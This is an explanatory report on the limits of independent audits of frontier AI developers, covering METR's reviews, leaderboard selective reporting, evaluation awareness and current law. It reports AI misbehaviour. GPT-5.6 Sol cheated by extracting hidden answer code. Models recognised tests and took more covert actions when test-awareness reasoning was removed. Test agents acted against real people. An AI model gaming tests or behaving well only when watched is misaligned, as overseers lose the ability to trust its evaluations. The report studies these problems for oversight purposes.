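METR (2026) reported in June that it had tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

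OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation report before publication. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

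METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' or users' wishes. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak. For example, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

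The review depended heavily on Anthropic's candour. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff then did a basic check and found those tasks no more worrying than the rest. That reassured METR, but an auditor with direct access could have drawn its own sample from that 4%.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 |
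|---|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one | Anthropic chose the model its report covered; the auditor also used its own separate tests |
| Documents | Setup guide and information about internal incidents | Unredacted risk report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review |
| Staff | Updated answers to a questionnaire | Answers to more than two dozen questions |
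| Time | Not stated | Less than a month with the final report, after an earlier version in February |
| What the auditor could not see | The internal systems needed to check whether models are learning to evade monitoring | Training and internal tests, except as Anthropic described them |

The auditor did not fully answer any of the four audit questions in either report. On genuineness, it collected some evidence itself, but reported no independent check that the GPT-5.6 Sol it received was the version customers would use. On representativeness, it chose its own tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and questioned whether Anthropic's tests reflected normal behaviour. It did not try to find models, training runs or incidents that the developers had left out, so neither report addresses completeness.

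A third report, which METR (2026) published in May, reviews only the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research. Some risk reports get no outside review. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested one for the August report but had not.

Logs can omit records by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages. An auditor who drew a random sample from that log would have found nothing wrong, because none of this traffic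 was in it.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers also publish test results voluntarily, which lets them choose the flattering ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured this selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking that companies often advertise.

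Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%. They also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard, and the scores differed by 17 points by chance.

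The large companies also got more data, which they could use to train models to do well on the site. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 openly downloadable models together received an estimated 29.7%.

The site's operators replied that any company could submit private versions, and that they published scores only for models that companies later released. They also said the simulation treated real differences in quality as luck. They have a point, because releasing a version that really is better is ordinary product development. If the versions' scores differ only by luck, the winner's score will be too high at first, but new votes after release should correct it. Until then, readers need to know how many versions the company tried, and they can't see that number when the testing is private.

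Meta also entered a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released to the public. The entered version, an experimental one tuned for conversation, reached second place. When the operators added the public version, it came 32nd. The operators tightened their rules that month, and after the paper appeared they promised a new method of choosing which models visitors compare. They still allow private testing.

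### Models that recognise a test

An auditor could choose the model version and every question and still get a misleading sample if the model recognises the tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests. It takes a forbidden shortcut in only 1% of the tests it recognises, but in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests. The auditor will see the shortcut in about 2.8% of tests (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). Running more tests will make this estimate more precise, but won't bring it closer to 10%.

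Evaluators have found that recent models recognise tests much more often. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gave rates of 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) and disclosed this more often (11%).

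The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which covers newer models, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. These studies measured different things, so their figures don't form a single trend. A high rate is less worrying if the model suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, since it would have the same reason to behave well there.

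Experimental evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two results agree in direction, but the size of the effect may differ in real use because editing a model's reasoning is artificial.

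Ordinary users can't make such edits, so Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning, its activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) and versions with fewer safeguards, along with permission to retrain it. Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview found unspoken recognition of being tested at a rate of 6.5% in the activations, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. Some developers can also suppress a model's suspicion during tests, and Apollo Research says outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

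The case for access is strong for tests of deception, even though Apollo Research conducts such tests and would benefit from it. But access would not help an auditor find undisclosed models.

METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and so might also notice something worse. But METR warned that if future models show fewer faults, they may have learned to hide them, and that checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

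Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these problems, as road tests did with Volkswagen's cars. METR was more confident about Claude Opus 4.6 because the public had already used it for weeks without major incidents. An auditor could also read a random sample of real conversations with personal details removed, if the sample came from a complete log.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons besides trade secrets and privacy to be careful about giving auditors access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, and thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Export controls may restrict what foreign auditors can see. An auditor who works for several rival developers might pass on secrets by accident.

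Evaluators can also cause harm when they test AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. By October it could resume most of its work.

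Readers often lose little when a developer keeps material confidential. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

These reasons justify controlled access, such as letting auditors work on the company's premises or on secure computers. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Trade secrets can also justify letting the company check a report before publication, but not letting it block the report's conclusions about safety.

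### What the law requires

No law in the table below gives an independent auditor the access that AAL-3 would need.

| | Who appoints the auditor | Guaranteed access | Systems the company has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The company, under a voluntary code; the European Commission can also appoint experts | The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code | Companies must notify the Commission of very large models |
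| California | The company, if it chooses to have one | None for outside auditors | Companies must report on risks from internal use, and some staff have whistleblower protection |
| New York, from January 2027 | The company, if it chooses to have one | None for outside auditors | The state relies mainly on companies' own reports |
| US federal government | The company, under a voluntary accord | None in law | No general duty to declare them |

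The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Companies can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, which normally requires independent outside evaluators. The company chooses the evaluators, and there are exceptions, for instance if it can't find anyone qualified. Apollo Research notes that, under the code, adequate access for in-house evaluators includes a model's reasoning and activations, and wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access.

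The European Commission's own powers under the EU AI Act are the closest thing in these laws to an audit that the company doesn't control. However, the Commission can use them only on models it knows exist. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they cover models used only internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could alert it to unreleased models if the summaries are honest. New York's RAISE Act is similar. It creates a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents.

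No general federal law requires audits of AI developers. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as continued self-regulation.

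The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

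The external auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls work. The accord covers models during training as well as after release, so it should apply to unreleased ones. However, none of its four layers includes a search for models that a company fails to mention. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Without either, a company that hid a model from its auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord.
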